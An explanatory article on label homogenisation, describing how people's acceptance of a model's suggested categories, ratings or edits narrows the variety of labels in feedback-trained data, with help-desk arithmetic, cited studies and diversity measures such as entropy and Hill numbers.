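# Label homogenisation in user-feedback training data: why variation in responses shrinks when a system learns from its own recommendations

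## How a system's suggestions become its next training labels

Label homogenisation is a loss of variety in training data that occurs when people see a machine's answer before they give their own. A label is any answer attached to a case, such as a category, a tag, a star rating or an approved reply. Machine-learning models learn from large collections of labelled cases, which many products now gather through ordinary use. A photo service might propose tags, a film site might display a predicted rating, or a help desk might offer a category for each incoming message. The product logs the user's response, and engineers train the next model on the log. Because people often accept the suggestion they see, the logged labels can vary less than if the same people had answered without one. The next model learns from these less varied labels and then makes its own suggestions to users.

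### One retraining round

For example, the help desk of a subscription service might use software to sort customer tickets into four categories: billing, account access, technical fault and cancellation. Each ticket goes through five steps.

1. The ticket arrives, and the model works out a probability for each category from the text.
2. The tool shows the most probable category to a support agent (a human employee). This is the *suggestion*.
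3. The agent accepts the suggestion, changes it to another category, or ignores it and gets on with the customer's problem.
4. The log stores the ticket with whatever category the field holds at the end.
5. Once enough tickets have piled up, engineers train a new model on the log and put it in place of the old one.

These steps make up one *retraining round*. A label is *assisted* if the agent who gave it saw a suggestion for that ticket, and *unassisted* otherwise.

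*TickIt* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system that follows this pattern closely, at ByteDance's cloud platform, Volcano Engine. A large language model reads support tickets and alerts an analyst when one looks serious. The analyst can upvote or downvote the alert, or follow a link to the customer's chat. An upvote turns the model's own output into the stored label, and following the link without voting counts as indirect approval. Between August and December 2024 the tool escalated 2,012 of 20,066 tickets. Analysts voted on 472 of the escalations and approved about 81% of them. After further training on this feedback, the model caught 91.2% of the tickets that deserved escalation, up from 82.1%. But the "correct" answers for the test tickets came from the same kind of vote, by analysts who had already seen the alert, so the gain partly reflects closer agreement with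 labels the model had influenced.

Ignored suggestions are harder to interpret. If the agent never touches the field, it keeps the model's answer, and the log looks the same as if the agent had agreed. Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020), in *SURF*, a study from the bank J.P. Morgan, point out that a silent user may be busy, lazy or no longer using the system. But silence can also mean agreement. *Civil Society in the Loop* (2025), on a tool that classifies Telegram posts, notes that users tend to speak up when they disagree with a label and leave agreement unmarked.

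### A batch of 1,000 tickets

Suppose 1,000 tickets arrive that read roughly like "My plan stopped working after Monday's payment, please sort it out." With no suggestion on the screen, agents would file 50% of them under billing, 30% under account access, 15% under technical fault and 5% under cancellation. The model cannot tell the tickets apart, so it gives each one the same probabilities. Even if it has learned this split perfectly, a tool that displays the most probable category will suggest billing for all 1,000.

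That design is sensible. Always suggesting billing matches what the agent would have said half the time, while drawing the suggestion at random in the proportions 50/30/15/5 would match only 36.5% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05²). *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the same toy case with photographs. If a dataset has two nurses for every doctor and the pictures are otherwise indistinguishable, the most accurate classifier tags every new picture "nurse".

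How much of this reaches the log depends on *reliance*, written *a*: the share of recorded labels that simply follow the suggestion, with no independent judgement behind them. The remaining 1 − *a* come out as they would have done unassisted. Billing's recorded share is then *a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.5, and each other category keeps 1 − *a* of its original share. With *a* = 0.4 the batch looks like this:

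| | Billing | Account access | Technical fault | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What agents would say unassisted | 500 | 300 | 150 | 50 |
| What the tool suggests | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What the log records | 700 | 180 | 90 | 30 |

Agents accepted 70% of the suggestions, but they relied on the model for only 40%. In the other 300 acceptances, agents looked at the ticket and chose billing themselves. The 70% also doesn't measure the model's accuracy, since agents would have agreed with it half the time without seeing its suggestion.

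This is label homogenisation, in which recorded labels vary less than unassisted labels for the same cases would, because users saw suggestions. One measure of the loss is the drop in the *effective number of labels*, which is the number of equally common labels that would have the same entropy (a standard measure of spread) as the observed mix. Here it falls from about 3.1 to about 2.4.

A single fixed *a* is a simplification. It assumes that agents who do not follow the suggestion are unaffected by it, which may well be false, and that everyone relies on the tool equally. The simulated users in *SURF* follow a similar model, except that each person has a separate probability of returning the classifier's label instead of giving their own opinion.

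The company can easily recover the middle row of the table if it keeps *provenance*, a record of which suggestion accompanied each label, which model version made it, and whether the agent accepted, changed or ignored it. It can't recover the top row from assisted labels, so it also needs a *reference sample*, a random set of tickets for which the tool withholds the suggestion and agents choose labels unprompted.

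### What makes labels vary

Labels in a log vary for several reasons. Much of the variation comes from the tickets themselves. A disputed invoice and a crash report should get different labels, and a month with more outages will have more technical faults. Some variation comes from people reading the same ticket differently, and some comes from users' habits, as when one agent files anything unclear under billing and a colleague files it under technical fault.

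*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports such habits among the people who labelled one language dataset, VariErr. They differed in how often they used each label as well as in how often they agreed with one another. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) used the same dataset to separate the sources of variation. Their statistical model has terms for how ambiguous the item is, each labeller's stable tendencies, differences in what labellers sincerely take the right answer to be, and passing lapses such as fatigue. The results depended on which answer was treated as correct. When it was the majority answer, items differed from one another much more than labellers did (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When it was each labeller's own later judgement, labellers differed much more than items (1.19 and 0.05).

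A help desk can rarely do this analysis, because each ticket normally goes to one person. *Some people aren't worth listening to* (Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues, 2020) describes this constraint for a shared support mailbox, where each document gets one piece of feedback, so there is no second opinion to compare it with. The 1,000-ticket batch avoids this by treating tickets that look identical to the model as one ticket labelled many times. But the 50/30/15/5 split then combines several sources of variation, and suggestions reduce all of them at once. Some of the 150 technical-fault labels may reflect habit, some a genuine difference in interpretation, and some a clue in the customer's account history that was available to the agent but not to the model.

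### Why disagreement can carry information

For a long time, machine learning researchers usually collected several labels per case, kept the majority answer and discarded the rest as error. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term *human label variation* for plausible variation in labelling, as distinct from slips of attention. It arises because the case is ambiguous, the labeller is unsure, people genuinely disagree, or more than one answer is correct. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold.

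The minority labels in the help-desk batch carry useful information. An agent who files the ticket under billing is guessing that a charge failed, while one who chooses technical fault may remember an outage that produced the same complaint. The split between them is a rough estimate of how often each cause lies behind that sort of message. It also suggests that the categories overlap and that the agent needs to ask the customer a follow-up question. A model that learned from the split could report 50% confidence in billing, while one that learned from 1,000 billing labels would report near certainty.

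There is some evidence that people mean their minority answers. In the data that Chew and colleagues used, four people labelled 500 sentence pairs and explained each choice, then judged the pooled answers two months later without knowing whose they were. On ambiguous items, the odds that a labeller would depart from the majority were about nine times higher, but the odds that they would reject their own earlier answer were, if anything, lower (an odds ratio of 0.68). The ninefold figure may be unreliable, because the ambiguity flag was derived from the pattern of annotations itself and only four people did the labelling. Still, people who disagreed with the majority on ambiguous items generally did not reject their answers later.

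Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that variation among people is worth preserving for its own sake (*Selbstzweck* means an end in itself), particularly in the preference data that companies use to train chatbots. They cite an analysis of two such datasets in which more than 30% of examples contained disagreement. Pure error explained less than a quarter of those cases. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) treats it as established that models which learn from preserved disagreement better reflect the range of human interpretations.

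Not all variation in labels is good. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) argues that observed variation is a mixture of signal and noise. It also describes a circular argument in which researchers infer that a task is subjective because labels vary, then excuse the variation because the task is subjective. A help desk may also have good reasons to want uniform labels. *Analyzing HPC Support Tickets* (2020), from the Los Alamos supercomputing help desk, presents suggested categories partly as a way to reduce subjectivity in consultants' choices, which feed the desk's reports. That aim is reasonable, but suggestions standardise labels on whatever the model currently ranks first, and nobody has decided that this is the right convention. If a team wants all such tickets under billing, it can write that down, and then the unassisted labels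 will converge too.

### What label homogenisation is not

Ordinary label noise usually makes the mix of categories more even. If 10% of agents in the batch mis-click and select one of the four categories at random, the counts become 475, 295, 160 and 70, which is slightly flatter than before. Suggestions instead push labels towards the model's top-ranked category, which makes some standard corrections unreliable. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates true labels from several unreliable labellers, assumes that they err independently. Lockhart and colleagues found that it performs poorly with busy users, whose labels are correlated with the classifier's.

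Genuine agreement is the easiest thing to confuse with homogenisation because the log can look identical. If unassisted agents had filed 700 of the 1,000 tickets under billing, a log with 700 billing labels would have lost no variation. Agreement statistics do not help tell the two apart. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on data labelling, that high agreement scores can conflate manufactured consensus with data quality.

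This loop also differs from training a model on machine output that no person has reviewed. In Taori and Hashimoto's set-up, each round adds some fresh human labels and some unchecked labels from the current model. In the help desk, every label passes through a person before it is logged. The arithmetic is similar, since a reliance of 0.4 adds the same mix of labels as a round in which 40% are unreviewed machine output. But reliance depends on human behaviour, so it can change with the wording of a button or the length of a shift, and nobody can measure it by counting the rows that came from the model.

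### Other names, other settings

The literature has no single name for the effect. Three neighbouring terms come up most, and each covers something slightly different.

The term *preference pollution* comes from *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022). It means the influence of a displayed recommendation on the rating a person gives after consuming the item, even though the rating should depend on the experience alone. It is probably the closest match for the process described in this section. The paper distinguishes it from the better-known problem that recommendations steer what people watch, which makes the ratings unrepresentative without necessarily distorting any one of them.

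The term *algorithmic confounding* comes from *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017). Algorithmic confounding occurs when a platform models its users' behaviour without accounting for the influence of its own recommendations. In the paper's simulations, this led to *homogenisation*, meaning that users came to choose more similar items.

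Users can become more alike without the overall mix of labels narrowing. Suppose one agent always chooses "billing" and another always chooses "account access". If a tool suggested each category at random half the time and both agents accepted every suggestion, their records would become alike, but the overall mix would stay at 50/50. Recommender research also defines homogenisation in different ways. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) compared two reasonable definitions and found that every recommender made users more alike than an ideal one would by Chaney and colleagues' measure, but some made them less alike by the other.

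The loop occurs in at least five settings. One is tagging, where users let a model tag their photos and post the result, and developers later collect the photos as training data. Another is ratings, where people who see an artificially raised or lowered prediction give higher or lower scores themselves. A third is ticket and document sorting, which includes the help desk. In a fourth, assisted annotation, paid labellers check a model's proposed answers instead of writing their own. Munir and colleagues identify this shift across the papers they reviewed, and report that these workers are markedly more inclined to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree.

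Chat and writing assistants are the newest case, and their "label" is a whole passage of text. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of the context, the assistant's draft and the user's edited version. If the user changes nothing, the paper calls it an "empty edit". Training on the final text makes the unchanged draft the target. Training on the cost of edits gives the draft a perfect score, because the cost is zero. Training on preferences, which treats the edited version as better than the draft, provides no training signal here because the two are identical. So two of the three methods reward a draft that the user may barely have read. The paper assumes that edits are of reasonable quality because users have a stake in their own work, which is more plausible for an important email than for a routine one. Chat logs also call for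 caution because, in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), training on the feedback in them raised scores on one benchmark but had no effect on a harder one.

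## Finding where the suggestion enters the label

A log of assisted labels does not show why users accepted the suggestions or why some cases have no label. To find out, an auditor has to check two properties that Adomavicius and colleagues distinguish for ratings, and that apply equally well to tickets. Labels are *representative* when the labelled cases are a fair sample of all the cases the system handles. They are *independent* when each label depends only on the user's judgement of the case and not on the system's prediction. If a film site's only ratings came from teenagers watching horror films, its data would be unrepresentative even if the teenagers rated honestly. If it had ratings for a random sample of films, but viewers moved their scores towards the predicted rating on the screen, the data would be representative but not independent.

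Suggestions make labels less independent when a busy user leaves a wrong suggestion in place, or when a user examines the case but drifts towards the suggested answer. They make the data less representative when users can respond only to what the system shows them, or when engineers keep only accepted suggestions for training. Reweighting the data can correct an unrepresentative sample but not distorted labels.

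### Silence stored as agreement

Suppose the help-desk tool files a login problem under billing, and the agent solves it without changing the category. The log stores "billing", just as it would if the agent had agreed with the tool's choice.

A record of clicks can't distinguish agents who read the suggestions from agents who ignore the field, but acceptance rates over many tickets can. Agents who read the suggestions should accept fewer of them where the model is often wrong, while those who ignore the field will be recorded as accepting nearly all of them.

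In *SURF*, Lockhart and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm. Each user's probability of being busy, ε, plays the part of reliance in the help desk: it is the chance that the recorded answer is just the classifier's label. The user's own opinion may itself be wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the classifier's label for a given case is right. The algorithm assumes that a user who is paying attention agrees with the classifier with probability *p*. So the recorded answer will

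- agree with the classifier with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*, and
- disagree with it with probability (1 − ε)(1 − *p*).

Only a user who looked can disagree. Agreement is weak evidence either way when *p* is high, but suggests that the user was busy when *p* is low. For each user, *SURF* picks the ε that makes the whole record of agreements and disagreements most likely.

If *p* is the same for every case, a user who agrees with a share *r* of the suggestions has ε = (*r* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). In the batch of 1,000 tickets, agents accepted 70% of the suggestions and would have chosen billing 50% of the time anyway, so ε = (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4, the reliance the example started from. The next table uses the same formula to show how often three agents would accept suggestions of varying quality.

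| Share of suggestions that are right | Never busy (ε = 0) | Sometimes busy (ε = 0.4) | Mostly busy (ε = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 94% | 97.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 76% | 90% |
| 30% | 30% | 58% | 82.5% |

The three agents differ mainly on tickets the model handles poorly, so those are the tickets to examine.

Nobody knows *p* at the start, so *SURF* begins with a rough guess. It estimates the right answers from all the labels, treating the classifier as one more user. It uses those answers to estimate each person's typical mistakes and busyness, then estimates the answers again, giving less weight to agreement from people who seem busy. It repeats this cycle until the estimates settle.

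Lockhart and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits with 15 simulated users. In one setting, the classifier was wrong half the time, users were wrong a quarter of the time and busy 30% of the time, and five users saw each image. A majority vote recovered the right digit for 76% of images, the Dawid–Skene method for about 90%, and *SURF* for 98.5%. When users were busy 40% of the time, CATD, another standard algorithm, did about as well as copying the classifier and ignoring every user. It recovered about 75%, 50% or 25% of the digits when the classifier's accuracy was 75%, 50% or 25%.

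*SURF* performs poorly when users are careless and the classifier is good. When users were wrong 75% of the time and busy 10% of the time, and the classifier was wrong 25% of the time, *SURF* recovered only 62% of the digits with all 15 users labelling each image, while Dawid–Skene recovered all of them. Lockhart and colleagues suspect that its busyness estimates are wrong in this case.

The simulated users also become busy at random, whereas real agents probably skip the field more often on a Monday morning or on the tickets that take longest to sort out. Missing responses would then be concentrated on the cases where a human label is most useful. A help desk doesn't have the several people per case that *SURF* needs. It could instead estimate *p* from a reference sample, as the share of similar tickets on which agents choose the model's answer unprompted.

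The source of *p* matters a great deal. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students check 50 knee X-rays from a public dataset for osteoarthritis, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect classifier. Measured against the dataset's labels, the classifier's help raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. One radiologist and two radiology trainees then graded the images again and found 23 of the 50 indeterminate. On the other 27, the increase from 78.4% to 80.8% was not statistically significant.

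The classifier had learned from the same public collection, so a student who followed it into one of the collection's mistakes would have scored as correct. The three readers did not agree with one another especially well, so their grades are an alternative standard rather than the final truth. Still, a help desk that checks its model against old assisted labels has the same problem. Its estimate of *p* will be too high, and agents who never look at the field will seem diligent.

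### Anchoring and the effort of correcting

Users who do look at the case can still give an answer closer to the suggestion than they would have given without it. Sometimes the cause is *anchoring*, in which a person's judgement shifts towards a value they have just seen. Sometimes the user doubts the suggestion, but changing it takes more work than accepting it. Either way, the log records a deliberate click or rating, which looks like an independent judgement.

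Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied the effort of correcting with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. With each table came a figure "according to the AI", and the worker had to say whether it was correct. There was no AI. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some, modelled on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables. They varied three things at random:

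- Some workers who marked a figure as wrong also had to type in the right one, while others only had to mark it.
- For some workers the first three figures were all correct, and for others all three were wrong.
- Some workers could win a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate tenth.

Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, four of which contained errors. Workers who had to type the right figure made fewer corrections, so they let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer right ones. The two effects roughly cancelled, with accuracy at 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it, and there was no difference in a regression that controlled for workers' characteristics.

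So a team that monitors only accuracy would miss this effect. The labels still moved towards the suggestions, because a worker who corrects less often keeps more of the machine's answers, right or wrong. The same thing would probably happen in a help desk where accepting "billing" takes no clicks but changing it means opening a menu and typing a reason. The sign would be a jump in acceptance after a redesign makes corrections take longer, with no change in the tickets.

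The other two manipulations had very little effect. Workers who had just seen three wrong figures in a row were no better at catching later errors. The bonus did not help either, perhaps because the workers were already trying, or because £0.75 for the top tenth was too small an incentive.

The journal version, which Beck and colleagues published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026, gives as much weight to who does the checking as to the typing. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more negative views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Reliance on the model therefore depends partly on the person, and a log from a team of AI enthusiasts will contain more of the model's answers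 than one from a team of sceptics. In a help desk, acceptance rates would vary widely among agents who handle similar tickets.

There is only weak evidence that careless acceptances are faster. Workers spent an average of 55 seconds both on the tables they judged correctly and on those they got wrong. The regression found that slower workers were more accurate, but the relationship is too weak for an auditor to identify individual careless acceptances.

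The experiment shows what makes people accept more suggestions. It had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how much the suggestions changed people's answers.

Experiments on ratings come closer to measuring that, because the researchers changed the suggestion. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, a 2013 paper by Adomavicius and colleagues, reports three laboratory studies. In two of them, participants rated a television programme immediately after watching it, and the predicted rating they saw differed between conditions. The third looked at how the effect varied with the size of the change to each person's predicted rating, and found that people's own ratings shifted continuously and roughly in proportion to that change.

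Adomavicius and colleagues estimated that ratings moved by about 0.35 stars on a five-star scale for each star added to or taken from the prediction. They found this effect for films, television, songs and jokes. A prediction that was two stars too high would therefore raise the average rating by about 0.7 stars.

Suppose two viewers would have given a film 2 and 4 stars, but both see a predicted rating of 3. If each reported rating puts 35% of the weight on the prediction and the rest on the viewer's own opinion, the recorded ratings are 2.35 and 3.65, and the gap shrinks from 2 stars to 1.3. The weights are an assumption, because the experiments measured the pull of the prediction and not this exact formula. The simple help-desk arithmetic treats an agent as either following the suggestion or ignoring it, but anchored users do something in between, so a count of exact matches would miss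 most of them.

The effect occurs even straight after viewing, so people can't be leaning on the prediction only because they have forgotten how much they liked something. It also occurs when money is involved. In another experiment, participants named their own price for songs they had just sampled, and raising the displayed rating by one star raised what they would pay by almost 20%. The prices ran from 0 to 99 cents, which counts against the idea that people merely copy a number from one five-star scale to another. In the 2013 paper, the effect depended on how reliable participants thought the system was, so they were probably treating the prediction partly as information about quality.

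When a displayed prediction pulls ratings towards itself, an effect Adomavicius and colleagues call preference pollution, predicted and actual ratings agree more closely and the recommender appears more accurate. Unless the system sometimes displays a different prediction, or none, an ordinary log does not show whether a prediction matched the rating because it was good or because it influenced the user. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) calls correcting the ratings afterwards "very problematic", most likely because the pull differs so much between users and items.

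Recording the user's answer both before and after the suggestion gives a better trace of its influence. In the X-ray study by Baltay and colleagues, students in the assisted condition gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, saw the classifier's result, and then gave a final diagnosis. The log could therefore show whether a student had agreed with the classifier from the start or switched to its diagnosis.

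*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared people's answers before and after they saw an AI's advice in a pathology task to measure how much weight they gave it, where 0 means keeping one's own estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's. The average was 0.51. People moved towards the advice whether it would improve their answer or make it worse, and they appeared to move further under time pressure. AI advice can have an even stronger influence. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen job applicants with simulated AI recommendations, and according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), choices followed severely biased recommendations around 90% of the time.

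### Users who do correct suggestions

People still reject many AI suggestions. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), researchers labelled social media posts, saw the AI's labels, and could then revise their own. On average they changed 16.15% of their labels, and 51.63% of the final labels still differed from the AI's. Even if every change had been towards the AI's label, they would have adopted it in only about a quarter of the cases where they had first disagreed. University teaching assistants in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) said that mistakes in AI-drafted feedback were easy to spot and fix. Workers in the emissions experiment caught 82% of the errors involving garbled digits and about 77% of those where the AI had apparently read the wrong cell of the table.

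But the social media researchers had chosen an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a help-desk agent who opens a ticket with "billing" already in the field has no earlier answer to stick to. How visible the error is also matters. Beck and colleagues found that workers caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required an understanding of the rules for counting emissions. Corrections aren't always improvements, since only 21% of workers accepted the suggested figure for one table where it was technically correct but the reason was obscure.

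Labels can homogenise even when nobody accepts a wrong answer. If the system suggests billing for the ambiguous ticket about a plan that stopped working after a payment, the category is reasonable, so an agent who would have chosen account access unprompted finds nothing to correct and moves on. Similarly, in *Reactive Writers* (2026), people readily accepted suggested text that they only tangentially agreed with, partly because judging a sentence is easier than writing one. The teaching assistants rarely asked for a new draft because the first was usually "good enough", and they made small edits instead.

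A team could therefore be very good at catching the model's mistakes and still lose most of its minority labels. An audit that tests only whether users catch planted errors will overstate how independent their labels are on ambiguous cases. The audit also needs to examine those cases separately, comparing users' labels with labels made without the model's suggestions.

### Responses only to what the system shows

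A system can also narrow its data without changing anyone's answer, by choosing which cases people get to label. The ByteDance ticket system collected votes only on the tickets it escalated, about a tenth of the total. Analysts could reject a false alarm, but if the model failed to escalate a serious ticket, they had no alert to vote on. Feedback collected this way contains plenty of information about false alarms and almost none about missed cases.

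The model's predictions may also determine who gives feedback. In *SURF*, Lockhart and colleagues mention a company that forwards every email labelled "finance" to the accounts department, so only accounts staff can give feedback on it. If a help desk sends predicted billing tickets to a billing team, the people labelling them will be those most used to seeing customers' problems as billing problems.

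Statisticians call such data *missing not at random*, meaning that the chance of a label being absent depends on what the label would have been. Suppose a viewer would rate five thrillers 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3, and five documentaries 5, 2, 2, 1 and 1. A site that recommends only thrillers collects five honest ratings that average 4.0, but the average over all ten films is 3.1. The log also omits the one documentary the viewer would have rated 5.

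Adomavicius and colleagues note that ratings would lean positive even without recommendations, because people seek out what they expect to enjoy. Recommendations increase this skew. A missing click is also hard to interpret, since the user may never have noticed the item. Adomavicius and colleagues report that counting missing responses as dislikes, as some developers do, can improve a recommender's performance but biases evaluation towards models that favour popular items over individual taste.

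The same ambiguity affects chat assistants. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) considers systems that learn from actions such as copying a reply. Users often copy a good answer to a factual question, but they rarely copy anything in open conversation, so the log can look the same whether or not they were satisfied.

An auditor can find this gap only if the system records what it displayed, including items that drew no response, and what it could have displayed but didn't. The auditor can then compare the displayed cases with the full stream. If 15% of incoming tickets look like technical faults but only 4% of the tickets that agents reviewed do, the display rule has filtered out much of that category before any agent gave an opinion. A provenance record attached only to finished labels cannot show this, because the missing cases have no labels.

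Experiments by Adomavicius and colleagues give direct evidence that this failure can occur without any anchoring. When participants saw lists of recommended items with predicted ratings, the predictions had the usual pull on their own ratings, but lists without predicted ratings had no discernible pull. So a plain list can leave the ratings independent while still determining which items get rated.

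### Selection before training

The last place to look is the code that turns the log into a training set. Users may have read the tickets and changed the category where they disagreed, and the log may have recorded each change, but a script can then keep only the rows marked "accepted" because an accepted suggestion looks like a clean positive example. In the batch of 1,000 tickets, this keeps 700 billing labels and discards all 300 corrections, so the next model is trained on only one category after a single round.

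The log doesn't show this loss because the log itself is correct. The auditor has to compare it with the training file for each retraining round, row by row or at least category by category. If account access makes up 18% of the log and 0% of the training file, the category was lost after users had responded.

Choosing positive examples by acceptance also changes the mix of cases. If a chat company trains on copied replies, answers to factual questions will be overrepresented, because people copy those more often. The company would have selected for a type of question while believing it had selected for quality.

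Filters for unreliable users pose a subtler version of the same problem. In *Some people aren't worth listening to*, the companion paper to *SURF*, Lockhart and colleagues give each user a trust score, the share of that person's labels that match the classifier's. One rule drops feedback from anyone at or below the average score, and another uses a fixed threshold instead. They tested the approach on newsgroup emails and Reuters news articles, with simulated pools of five users. Some users always gave the right label, some chose at random, and some consistently mixed up certain categories. With a threshold of 0.3 and no filtering for the first three rounds, the classifier learned to ignore unreliable users and improved.

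The 0.3 threshold makes sense for that test because, with four categories, a user who picks at random matches the classifier about a quarter of the time and so falls just below the threshold. But the simulated users responded only to the true label, whereas real users defer to the classifier's suggestions, which raises their scores.

Suppose 40% of the help-desk agents accept every suggestion, while the other 60% always use their own judgement. On the ambiguous batch, the first group matches the model every time and scores 1.0. The second group chooses "billing" half the time and scores 0.5. The average is 0.7, so the rule that drops below-average users removes the entire second group, and the training set again contains only "billing" labels. The fixed threshold would keep both groups but still drop an agent who reads most of these messages as account problems and chooses "billing" only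 20% of the time. Scoring agents against colleagues' unassisted labels would avoid rewarding them for accepting suggestions. However, each ticket goes to one person, so the comparison would have to use batches of similar tickets, and an agent with an unusual but defensible reading could still look unreliable.

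## Measuring how much variation has been lost

Once an audit has found where suggestions enter the labels, the next step is to estimate how much variation they removed by comparing the mix of labels agents give unprompted with the mix in the log. In the ambiguous help-desk batch, unprompted agents choose billing, account access, technical fault and cancellation in the proportions 50/30/15/5. Suppose the proportions in the log are now 80/12/6/2, as they would be if reliance had risen to 0.6.

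### How spread out the labels are

*Entropy* measures how hard it is to guess a label drawn at random from a mix. If *p*ᵢ is the share of label *i*, then

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The four labels contribute 0.50, 0.52, 0.41 and 0.22 bits of entropy in the unprompted mix, for a total of 1.65 bits. In the recorded mix they contribute 0.26, 0.37, 0.24 and 0.11 bits, for a total of 0.98.

Few people have a feel for bits, so it helps to convert entropy into the effective number of labels, 2 to the power H, which falls from 3.13 to 1.97. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) explains that this measure behaves sensibly under pooling. If the help desk merged with another that used four other categories in the same proportions, the effective number would double to 6.27, while entropy would rise only from 1.65 to 2.65 bits. We can therefore say that the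 log has lost 37% of its effective labels, whereas "40% of its entropy" has no such plain meaning.

Another measure is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the mix agree, Σ *p*ᵢ², which rises from 0.365 to 0.658. One divided by this chance is also an effective number, and it falls from 2.74 to 1.52. Ecologists call the chance Simpson's index, and *Beyond species-area curves* (2026) uses it alongside entropy to track species.

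The two effective numbers differ because they give rare labels different weight. Both belong to a family called *Hill numbers*:

D = (Σ *p*ᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The higher the order q, the less sensitive the measure is to rare labels, as *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains. Order 0 counts the labels in use. Order 1, defined as a limit of the formula, is the entropy version. At infinite order, only the most common label matters.

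| Measure | Formula | Unprompted mix | Recorded mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in use (order 0) | count | 4 | 4 |
| Entropy | −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ | 1.65 bits | 0.98 bits |
| Effective number (order 1) | 2^H | 3.13 | 1.97 |
| Chance that two random labels agree | Σ *p*ᵢ² | 0.365 | 0.658 |
| Effective number (order 2) | 1 / Σ *p*ᵢ² | 2.74 | 1.52 |
| Effective number (infinite order) | 1 / largest share | 2.00 | 1.25 |

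A dashboard that reports "all four categories still in use" would show no change. A team should choose the order before it sees the results, so that it can't pick whichever one looks best. Order 1 is a reasonable default, partly because it can be separated cleanly into variety within groups and variety between them.

### How far the mix has moved

Measures of spread do not depend on which labels are common. If the proportions were reversed from 50/30/15/5 to 5/15/30/50, every figure in the table would stay the same, although the data would now describe a very different set of customers.

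*Total variation distance* catches this. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares:

½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ| = ½ (0.30 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.03) = 0.30

Here *r*ᵢ is the recorded share. Turning one mix into the other would mean changing the category of 30 labels in every 100. This is half the reliance of 0.6 because half of the agents who followed the suggestion would have chosen billing anyway.

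Some studies use *Kullback–Leibler divergence* instead, Σ *r*ᵢ log₂(*r*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ), which comes to 0.28 bits here. It isn't symmetric (swapping the two mixes gives 0.32), and it becomes infinite if the log contains a label that the unprompted sample lacks. Total variation distance is easier to explain and has neither problem.

Suggestions can also make a rare label more common, in which case a measure of spread may miss the damage or even show an improvement. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked online workers to tag 200 quotations from community conversations about vaccines. By majority vote, workers without suggestions gave the tag "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotations, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggested tags gave it to 19. The suggestions had moved the labels towards GPT-4's mix, in which that tag was more common.

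### Whether rare labels survive

In the help-desk log, cancellation falls from 5% to 2% of labels, a loss of 60%. The change is only 3 percentage points, compared with billing's gain of 30, so it is worth also reporting each label's recorded share divided by its unprompted share. This ratio is 1.6 for billing and 0.4 for each of the other three labels.

*Coverage* is the fraction of possible labels that appear in a batch, and it depends heavily on batch size. All four categories will almost certainly appear in 1,000 tickets. In a batch of 50, the chance of seeing no cancellations is about 8% with the unprompted mix and 36% with the recorded one. A coverage figure therefore needs a fixed batch size, and preferably a minimum count, such as ten tickets per label.

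Coverage is more useful where there are thousands of possible labels or items. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) simulated 20 rounds of film recommendations to 6,040 users, adding the users' choices to the data each time. Coverage, the share of films that appeared in at least one person's recommendations, declined. The divergence between the film genres in men's and women's profiles also dropped sharply with all three algorithms, and women, who made up 28% of users, moved further from their original tastes than men did. An average over all users would have hidden this difference, so an audit should also compute its measures separately for each team or user group.

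Nobody can list every tag that users of a photo site might type. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) gives a simple estimate of a sample's coverage, the share of all tagging accounted for by the labels in the sample. The estimate is 1 minus the fraction of the sample made up of labels that occur exactly once. If 40 of 500 recorded tags occur once, the estimated coverage is 0.92, so tags missing from the sample probably account for about 8% of all tagging.

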